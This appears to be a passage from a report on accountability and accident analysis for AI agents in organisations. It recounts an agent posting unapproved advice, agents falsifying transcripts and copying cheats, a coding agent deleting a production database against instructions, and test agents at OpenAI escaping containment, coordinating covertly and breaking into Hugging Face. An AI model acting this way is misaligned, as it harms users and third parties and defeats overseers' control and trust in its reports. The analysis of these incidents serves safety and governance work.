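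Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that general disclosure rules will achieve much. They suggest that organisations instead specify which kinds of human involvement must stay open to inspection, and by whom. For the change of bank details, the label "written with AI" would be nearly useless to the manager. He needs a statement that the clerk phoned at 10.20, on the number already on file, and hasn't compared the invoice amount with the order. He can confirm the call through the phone system. To mislead him, the clerk would have to state something untrue, not just send a polished note. Nobody seems to have tested whether such statements avoid the disclosure penalty, but they give the reader a reason to trust that doesn't depend on style.

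### An agent's answer in a staff forum

In March 2026, an agent's advice led to a serious security incident at Meta. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* is based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

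An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours). Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. It said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

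Meta denies that the employee mistook the agent for a colleague. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a spokesperson as saying the employee was "fully aware" of dealing with a bot, as a footer on the post and the employee's own reply showed. The spokesperson added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the exposure would have been prevented if the engineer who acted on the answer had made other checks.

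If Meta is right, the case is more worrying for anyone who hopes that labels will solve the problem, because the employee knew that a machine had written the answer and still trusted it as much as a colleague's. The setting may explain this, since people who answer in a staff forum usually know something about the question and others can correct them. The employee may also have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had read its answer first. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that the footer showed that the post was unapproved.

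A review of the agent's permissions would probably have missed this danger, because the agent didn't change any system itself but wrote text that influenced a person who could. Only the "can influence through text" and "relies on the output of" arrows would show that path. A simple precaution would be to hold an agent's post as a draft until the person who asked for it signs it. That person might still approve it without reading it, but readers would at least know whom to question.

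### Vague goals and honest reports

The senders discussed so far were careless at worst, but delegation may also make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more if they reported a higher number.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting them. Only 12–16% were honest when they just had to set the machine a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or spelling it out for the machine.

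Goals in companies are often vague. A manager who would never ask a clerk to alter a figure might well tell an agent to make the quarter "look as strong as possible". The clerk might also refuse if he did ask her. In the experiments, language models carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human helpers did. A subordinate's reluctance is a safeguard that few companies write down, and they can lose it without noticing when an agent takes over the task.

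These were laboratory and online tasks for small sums, and participants didn't risk disappointing a colleague or losing a job, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to finance departments. The difference between rules and goals is still large enough to act on. A company can require people to give reporting agents explicit rules, such as which costs belong in which quarter, and to keep those instructions with the report so that anyone who relies on it can see what its author asked for.

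### Agents, people and mixed teams

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, and they said they trusted agents less than human workers. Each person judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for an agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both.

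Putting a person next to the agent therefore restored all the trust that people withheld from the agent alone. That trust is sensible if the person checks the agent's work. If the person approves it out of automation bias or forwards it unread, people are trusting the mixed team because of a check that doesn't happen.

Work was only one of the nine areas, and people wanted AI to do the entire task in 11.1% of the work scenarios. The agents were hypothetical and the "human worker" was unspecified, so the averages are weak evidence of how someone would compare an agent with a colleague they know. Many respondents said in their own words that they wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept the final decision.

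### When agents make trust less necessary

Agents may well improve matters by making it easier to check what colleagues say. People often rely on a colleague's word because checking it is slow, dull or badly timed. Allfirst's back office, for example, took John Rusnak's word for some trades instead of checking with Asian banks at night. An agent could have sent the requests and given staff the banks' replies in the morning, so that they had evidence from someone other than Rusnak.

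A ten-month trial at the security company eSentire gives this some support. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* reports that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly for routine work such as interpreting technical data. They asked for a recommendation in only 4% of the questions. They mainly used the model to understand evidence that they could also examine directly, and made the judgements themselves. But a minority of the analysts accounted for much of the use, and some used the model little after a single error or refusal. The trial used a chat model rather than an agent, and ITPro's account, which comes from an eSentire executive, doesn't show whether analysts came to depend less on their senior colleagues.

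Agents could also weaken gatekeepers, the people others must go through because only they know how something works. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that they had contacted a dozen teams in a week to find out who could help, and another complained that colleagues hoard resources. An agent that can search the company's records might answer many such questions in minutes. The benefit depends on whether it shows its sources. If it only gives an answer, the agent becomes a gatekeeper itself, and employees will find it faster than a colleague but harder to question.

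Some gatekeepers, such as senior doctors, also teach. A medical student in the Anthropic interviews asks an AI tool questions that feel too embarrassing to ask a senior doctor, and checks treatment plans with it before presenting them. The student gets answers immediately, and patients may benefit. But the senior doctor no longer finds out what the student doesn't know, and may trust the student with more than is safe.

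A company can keep most of the benefit by keeping some of these conversations. One of the Microsoft interviewees works alone with AI for long stretches, then returns to a colleague for a "sense check". It would make sense for a junior employee to schedule that conversation before the work goes to anyone who will rely on it, and to spend it on the parts they found hard.

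## Who answers for what an agent did

When a payment goes to a false account, people in the company will want to know who was responsible. That question has four parts: who caused the payment, who authorised it, who can explain it, and who bears the consequences. If people did all the work, the answers tend to overlap. If an agent did some of it, each answer may be a different party, as in this invented comparison:

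| Question | The clerk mistypes an account number | The agent copies a number from a forged letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the payment? | The clerk | The agent, the forger, and perhaps the analyst who loosened the agent's instructions |
| Who authorised it? | The manager | The manager approved the payment. The finance director had approved the use of the agent. |
| Who can explain it? | The clerk and the manager | The analyst, in part, if the logs are good enough |
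| Who bears the consequences? | The company loses the money. The clerk gets a warning. | The company loses the money. The manager gets a warning. |

Warning the clerk makes some sense, because she knows how the mistake happened and can avoid it next time. The manager can open more invoices in future, but he can't explain the agent's mistake or change its instructions.

### The moral crumple zone

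*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's use, the person nearest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe had also caused trouble for weeks, and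 the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Investigators later found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the automatic braking built into the car. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

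The person nearest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points to two differences from cases where the nearest person was blamed. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong unless patients reported pain.

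These are a few famous accidents, seen largely through the American press, so they don't show how often people take unfair blame. They do suggest that the risk is highest soon after a public failure, and when someone close to it appeared to be in charge. A manager who approves an agent's payments is in that position. A company can reduce the risk by finishing its investigation before announcing a cause.

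### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026, Amazon publicly attributed the AWS outage involving Kiro to "user error" over a misconfigured role. This explanation fits Elish's idea of the crumple zone well, because it blames a person and clears the technology.

The rest of the case fits less well. Kiro normally asks before it acts, so the engineer probably had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Amazon didn't name the engineer or mention any punishment. It reviewed the event as it does all its incidents, and the safeguards it announced afterwards changed the system. It didn't say who misconfigured the role. Engineers don't always set their own permissions, so the "user" may have been an administrator.

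A second dispute followed in March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this a user error, but added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

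That explanation is fairer because it includes the company's own systems. It still leaves out whoever let the wiki go out of date and whoever connected the tool to it, both of whom probably influenced the advice as much as the engineer who followed it.

Roytburg also relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff would discuss the document. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an awkward finding.

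On the public evidence, the moral crumple zone describes Amazon's language better than it describes how Amazon treated its engineers. Any company could guard against the problem by stating in every finding of user error who set the user's permissions and who supplied the information the user relied on.

### Sanctions that don't reach the agent

The threat of sanctions influences people's behaviour before anything goes wrong. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that organisations can delegate to people partly because people know that their actions now may affect what others allow them to do later. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose. Its operators can alter it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the consequences of its mistakes fall on the people and organisations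 around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

The main example is an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance or remove the diagnostic that shows a problem. Either change might let the simulation finish, but it would hide evidence that the scientists need. A scientist considering the same shortcut would know that it might cause them trouble later. In the supplier payment example, an agent told to clear a backlog might stop setting aside invoices with unfamiliar account numbers.

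DeBardeleben argues that an agent can predict the consequences of its actions without bearing them. An agent that foresees the harm may still take the shortcut if its task rewards finishing. Future agents may come to care about their own survival or reputation, but giving them a strong interest in keeping their authority could backfire, because they might then hide their defects or resist being shut down.

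This argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair. The pressure probably matters little for honest mistakes, since a clerk who misreads a digit isn't thinking about her career. Fear of punishment can also make people hide errors. The difference between people and agents matters most when someone knows a rule and is tempted to bend it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat they had seen accepted, even though they were told not to, which suggests that companies can't leave such cases to the agent.

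### What delegation to people rests on

Companies have always relied on colleagues whose minds they can't inspect. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that this delegation rests on institutions that took centuries to build, and that agents are harder to rely on because they lack four of the supports those institutions provide.

People are responsible for their decisions by default. If a clerk signs off an invoice, her employer can question and discipline her, and a court can make her testify. If an agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless the company has assigned someone. Meetings, audits and sign-offs also developed around the pace of human work, and agents can produce more work than these processes can handle.

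The other two supports concern judgement. Companies treat attempts to manipulate their staff as attacks and train people to resist them. Prompt injection makes an agent a larger and easier target. People also show when they are unsure, by hedging, asking someone senior or admitting they don't know, but AI systems write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them.

Dykstra, who works for the defence research company RTX BBN Technologies, doesn't claim that delegating to people is safe, and mentions insider threats and groupthink. Some of the four supports are also easier to replace than others. An organisation can assign responsibility by deciding who holds it and naming them, and it can limit an agent's output, which can give reviewers time to keep up. Resistance to manipulation and honest signs of doubt are much harder to supply because they depend on how the model behaves.

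### Firms already answer for machines

On one view, AI agents need no new theory of accountability, because whoever deploys one answers for it. The law already holds the people and companies that make and use autopilots and medical devices responsible, rather than the devices themselves, and companies already answer for work they give to contractors.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for wrong information from its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

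DeBardeleben accepts much of this reply and doesn't want to shift blame from companies to models. But "Who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops a bad action beforehand. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but someone still has to set up limits, checks and records before the agent acts.

The comparison with machines and contractors also has limits. Regulators certify an autopilot for a narrow job before anyone relies on it. A contractor can refuse a doubtful instruction, may carry insurance, and risks losing the client by doing poor work. An invoice agent lacks the autopilot's narrow task and the contractor's stake in the result, so the company has to supply more of the control itself. The comparison shows who owes the real supplier its money, but not which person inside the company should have noticed the false account number.

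### What the law asks of firms and managers

Existing laws assign some of these duties to particular people, but mostly to those at the top of large companies.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they are responsible for its internal controls and have evaluated them. Management must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. The securities regulator defines these controls to include procedures that give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

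These rules can cover an invoice agent if its payments are large enough to affect the accounts. Auditors test whether a control exists on paper and whether it works in practice. If the company relies on the manager's approval and an auditor finds that he never opens the invoices, the control has failed, even if every payment was correct. If a weakness is serious enough, management cannot report that its controls are effective.

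Britain's senior managers regime covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks and other large firms must also keep a "management responsibilities map", probably the closest legal equivalent to part of a trust map. The responsibilities map covers managers and governance, but not who relies on whose output.

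Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) that the UK regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The UK regime does this indirectly, by making a manager responsible for an area of the business, including any agents working there.

The EU's AI Act uses the word *deployer* for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

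A deployer can take on heavier duties without noticing. If a company gives a general-purpose agent a new, high-risk task, such as ranking job applicants, the Act treats the company as the system's provider, with most of a developer's duties. A department head could cause this by editing the agent's instructions.

None of these laws requires an ordinary company to list its agents or name an owner for each, so most companies will have to decide for themselves whether to do so.

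### How many organisations could answer

Surveys suggest that many organisations have given agents authority faster than they have assigned responsibility for it. Zorz reports that in an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 per cent said their organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This means that people at these organisations have stopped approving some actions, though they may still approve others.

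In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An investigator would need something closer to the second ability, and the 84% figure may reflect general confidence. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The comments on the results come from Illumio, which sells security software and benefits if companies worry about such gaps.

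Asana, which sells work-management software with AI agents, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, according to HR Dive. ITPro reports that a third didn't know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. Press accounts differ, however, and this third may instead be workers who thought nobody was responsible for an agent's mistakes or didn't know who was. Either result suggests that many mistakes go unreported. ITPro also cites a 2025 Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

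In Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents*, a survey of 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand, 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern. Salesforce sells agents, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate this concern.

### A register with names in it

A company can't assign responsibility for agents it doesn't know about. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access and what they had authority to do. Identity software, which Okta sells, is one way to find this out, but a small company could start with a spreadsheet.

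Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) suggests three questions: where the agents are, what they can connect to, and what they can do. An investigator would also want to know who answers for each one. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Business owner | Accounts manager. Answers for the results and decides which invoices the agent handles. |
| Technical owner | Head of IT. Answers for the agent's permissions, instructions and model version. |
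| Deputy for each owner | Deputy accounts manager. Head of security. |
| Acts for | The clerk, when entering invoices |
| May act on | Reads the mailbox and supplier file. Writes to the invoice form. |
| Who can stop it | Either owner, the treasury or the IT help desk, without asking anyone first |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier if an owner, the model or a tool changes |

The division between owners follows Nandakumara's advice to Zorz. The business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security owns the agent's limits and how quickly someone can stop it. Illumio's customers in security departments have reason to like this division, but it is also sensible because the accounts manager knows which payments look wrong and the technical staff know what the agent can reach. The written entry helps stop each owner from assuming a problem belongs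 to the other.

Naming an owner can also create a new moral crumple zone. If the accounts manager can't read the agent's logs, refuse a change to its instructions or stop it during the monthly close, the company has only decided in advance whom to blame. Before anyone accepts the role, the company should test whether that person can do all three. An owner with forty agents probably can't usefully answer for any of them.

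The Australian Government requires its agencies to give each AI agent a unique identity and to set boundaries of responsibility between agents. These boundaries help when several agents contributed to a wrong payment, but they only divide tasks between programs. The agency still needs to link each task to a person.

### Records that lead back to a person

A token that identifies both the agent and the clerk links the log to a person. To explain a payment, an investigator also needs to know which instructions and model version the agent used, what it read, what it changed, and which checks the payment passed. Alexander Feick of eSentire, who gives a similar list in ITPro, argues that a company can't defend or improve a workflow it can't reconstruct.

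When one agent hands work to another, Dykstra wants the chain of authority to lead back to a human in a form people can interpret. Besides the handover itself, the record should show what someone authorised, under what conditions, and who remained accountable at each step.

Different people also need different explanations. In Dykstra's scheme, an operator needs to know what the agent is doing now and how to intervene. An auditor needs the evidence behind each claim and the name of whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty. People affected by a decision need to know how to challenge it. For the supplier payment, the treasury would need a stop button, the auditor would need a full record, and the unpaid supplier would need a phone number to call to dispute the decision.

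An agent's log or account of its work can be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. The payment system and the gateway should therefore keep their own records where the agent can't edit them.

Dykstra proposes testing whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. An auditor could pick 20 of the agent's payments at random and try to trace each one. If all 20 can be traced to a person, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all payments can't be. Showing with the same confidence that the share is even smaller would require a larger sample.

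### Escalation, and what happens when an owner leaves

An escalation route should specify whom to contact when anyone notices a problem, what that contact may do, and who takes over if the contact doesn't respond. The Australian Government asks agencies to provide escalation protocols, human review and audit records at each decision point in an agent's workflow. Speed matters because the agent keeps working until someone intervenes. If it enters 40 invoices an hour and the treasury spends three hours finding out who owns it, staff have another 120 invoices to check.

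Whoever reports a problem should be able to have the agent stopped before anyone discusses the cause. The stop mechanism must work without the agent's cooperation, as DeBardeleben also recommends. People outside the organisation also need a way to report problems, because if a payment goes to the wrong party, the real supplier may be the first to notice that its money hasn't arrived.

Even a good register goes out of date when people change jobs. If the accounts manager leaves, the agent will go on entering invoices, and the register will still list the manager as the agent's owner. The company's usual leaving procedure should therefore include searching the register, ending any authority that agents hold on the departing person's behalf, and giving each of that person's agents a new owner who has explicitly accepted the job.

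The deputy can take over for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, until a new owner accepts. If nobody has accepted by then, the company could limit the agent to reading invoices and preparing drafts, or stop it. This follows Dykstra's principle that an agent's authority should shrink as the assumptions behind that authority become less certain. The deadline also gives the department a reason to find a new owner, because otherwise the manual work returns.

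The new owner needs background on the agent as well as a login. Britain's senior managers regime requires banks and other large firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information needed for the job. A handover note for the invoice agent could list its recent errors, any complaints from suppliers, the checks that staff have switched off and the reasons for each exception. The departing manager may be the only person who knows why the agent skips the account check for one supplier.

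The company can also test these rules by having an auditor compare when agents' owners left over the past year with when someone updated the register. The gap reflects what Dykstra calls *invalidation latency*, the time it takes to recognise that earlier assumptions no longer hold. A typical gap of four months would mean that agents typically worked for that long with nobody answering for them.

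## What accident analysis finds in agent failures

A register can show who is responsible for an agent, but not how the agent came to do harm. Investigators of air crashes and nuclear accidents have worked on similar questions for decades, and used to look mainly for a broken part or a careless operator. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply newer accident research to AI and point out that many accidents happen while every part works as intended. An investigator who looks only for a broken part may find none, and then blame whoever touched the system last.

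### Three explanations of accidents

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents normal for that reason. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It has *tight coupling* if one step follows another with too little slack for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can correct a timetabling mistake next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

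The theory helps explain why risk estimates can be badly wrong. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations often multiply the small probabilities of separate failures and then ignore the result. Suppose an accident requires four faults, each with a 5% chance. If the faults are independent, the chance of all four is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 160,000

But if three of them are permanent features that nobody regards as faults, the accident needs only the fourth, and the chance is 5%.

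Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers found it easier to accept such damage as normal. They mostly believed they were following the rules, because their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. She also described *structural secrecy*, in which dividing an organisation into separate units keeps information from those who need it. Knowledge about the seals was scattered among people at NASA and its contractors.

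The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from the *control structure*, the chain of controllers that give orders and receive feedback to keep a process safe. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or a regulator. In this model, accidents happen because a controller gave the wrong order, gave none, or lacked the feedback needed to give the right one.

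Perrow is the most pessimistic of the three. If he is right, a company should keep agents away from tightly coupled systems or slow those systems down, because extra safeguards also add complexity. Kroll and colleagues don't think disasters are freak events nobody could have foreseen. In the cases they review, people knew about the danger and the organisation didn't act, which suggests that better reporting could have prevented some of these disasters.

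### The steps of a STAMP analysis

STAMP has one method for use before an accident, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and one for use afterwards, called CAST. They ask similar questions. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough.
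2. Draw the control structure, with an arrow for each order and each kind of feedback.
3. Go through the orders and ask how each could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could bring each unsafe order about.

After an accident, the last stage is to explain why the decision made sense to the person who made it. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people acted in good faith on the information they had. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace the causes of failures involving several agents, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free because analysts use it to find out why and how an accident happened instead of who was at fault.

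The third stage uses a fixed list of four possibilities. In the supplier payment example, the order to stop the invoice agent could be unsafe in all four ways:

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The treasury notices odd payments but lets the agent continue. |
| Giving it causes harm | The help desk stops the agent halfway through an update and leaves the supplier file with a mixture of old and new account numbers. |
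| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | IT stops the agent after the bank has sent the money. |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | IT restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause. |

The list is simple, but it makes people consider cases they would probably otherwise skip. Many companies have thought about whether someone can stop an agent, but fewer have thought about who decides whether it can start again.

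### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates its accident to 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

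The agent deleted the volume using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent erased both in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane had told Railway's chief executive about the deletion on social media within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

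Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together the two accounts allow a rough STAMP analysis:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it made sense | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept a token with access to its whole account in an ordinary file | It believed the token could only manage web addresses. | A clear statement of the token's powers when someone created it |
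| The agent | Deleted a volume without asking | Unclear | Software to enforce the instruction to ask first |
| Railway | Carried out the deletion at once | Customers' automated programs relied on immediate execution. | A delay or a second confirmation |
| Railway | Kept backups in the same volume as the data | Neither account explains this. | A copy that customers could restore themselves after a deletion |

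The companies disagree about whether a token's powers could be limited. Crane writes that Railway had no way to do this. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token allowed far more than the work needed, as the engineer's role did in the AWS outage.

The agent's reasons are the hardest part of the accident to establish. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. *Empty Pockets*, a sceptical commentary in The Daily WTF, replies that a model will confess to almost anything if asked in the right way. That seems correct, because an investigator can ask a person what she knew at the time, but an agent's answer is new text that may have little connection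 with what produced the action. Logs from the time are better evidence. The agent's answer does match other reports that it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

An analyst looking for a single root cause would probably blame the agent or the token. If the agent is the cause, the remedy is a better model, but Crane was already paying for Anthropic's best. If the token is the cause, PocketOS should use tokens with narrower permissions, but that would leave the backups where they were. An analyst using Perrow's theory would look at how these ordinary facts combined, and at the speed of the failure, since nobody can step in within nine seconds.

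Railway's main repair was to loosen the coupling. Its web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its interface for programs did not. Railway has since given both the same delay. This case supports Kroll and colleagues as well as Perrow, because someone at Railway had foreseen accidental deletion and built a good safeguard, but only in the dashboard that people used. Railway also stated in its documentation, as Crane found, that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

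Vaughan's explanation, normalisation of deviance, is harder to apply. The Daily WTF argues that teams like PocketOS's turn off approval prompts and go a long time without consequences. That would fit, but The Daily WTF is an outsider, and Crane doesn't mention turning anything off.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The organisational history comes mostly from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident:

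| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Agents in many separate tests used one shared credential for an internal software store. | OpenAI had chosen this design so that agents could install software. |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the store, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Training and testing continued. |
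| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store. | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new work. |
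| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident weren't aware of the messages or of what they meant. | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed that agents had reached the internet again and were entering Hugging Face's systems. | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in. | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and made its role public. |

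Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). The agents also reached a customer of the company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The loss in this case is unauthorised access to another company's systems. Three decisions match the fixed list of unsafe orders: nobody stopped the test on 27 June, someone allowed the tests to resume on 7 July while the danger remained, and the final order to stop came about a week after the break-in.

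Missing feedback explains much of this. The decisions in July didn't take into account what the internal team saw in May. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

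It is harder to find out why each decision made sense. The technical report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the test once responders knew where it came from. The restart is easier to understand. The security team had found a flaw in a piece of software, closed the known routes and told the maker, which would have been enough if the flaw had been the only problem. Rebuilding the store also removed the agents' messages, the most visible sign of a different problem, from the live system.

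Perrow's idea of complex interactions applies to the shared store. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work in isolation, but the store created an unintended connection between them. A map of permissions alone would have shown that many agents could each install software. Adding arrows for influence through text might have shown that each could also write something the others would read.

The public record of the missed signals fits structural secrecy better than normalisation of deviance. Normalisation requires a group that sees repeated deviations and gets used to them, but at OpenAI different people seem to have seen different parts. The remedies also differ, because a group that has become used to a danger needs an outsider to question it, while a divided organisation needs a rule that brings separate observations together. Both may have happened, but establishing that would take interviews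 and internal messages, as it did for Vaughan.

### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

OpenAI's remedies mostly follow the second approach. It is writing *escalation triggers*, which list the behaviour staff must report upwards and the response each type requires. This behaviour includes attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also promises to name the teams that must take part and to clarify *decision rights*, meaning who may pause the work, isolate a system, inform outsiders or approve a restart.

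OpenAI now contacts staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that stops a test if nobody responds. By 18 November, OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

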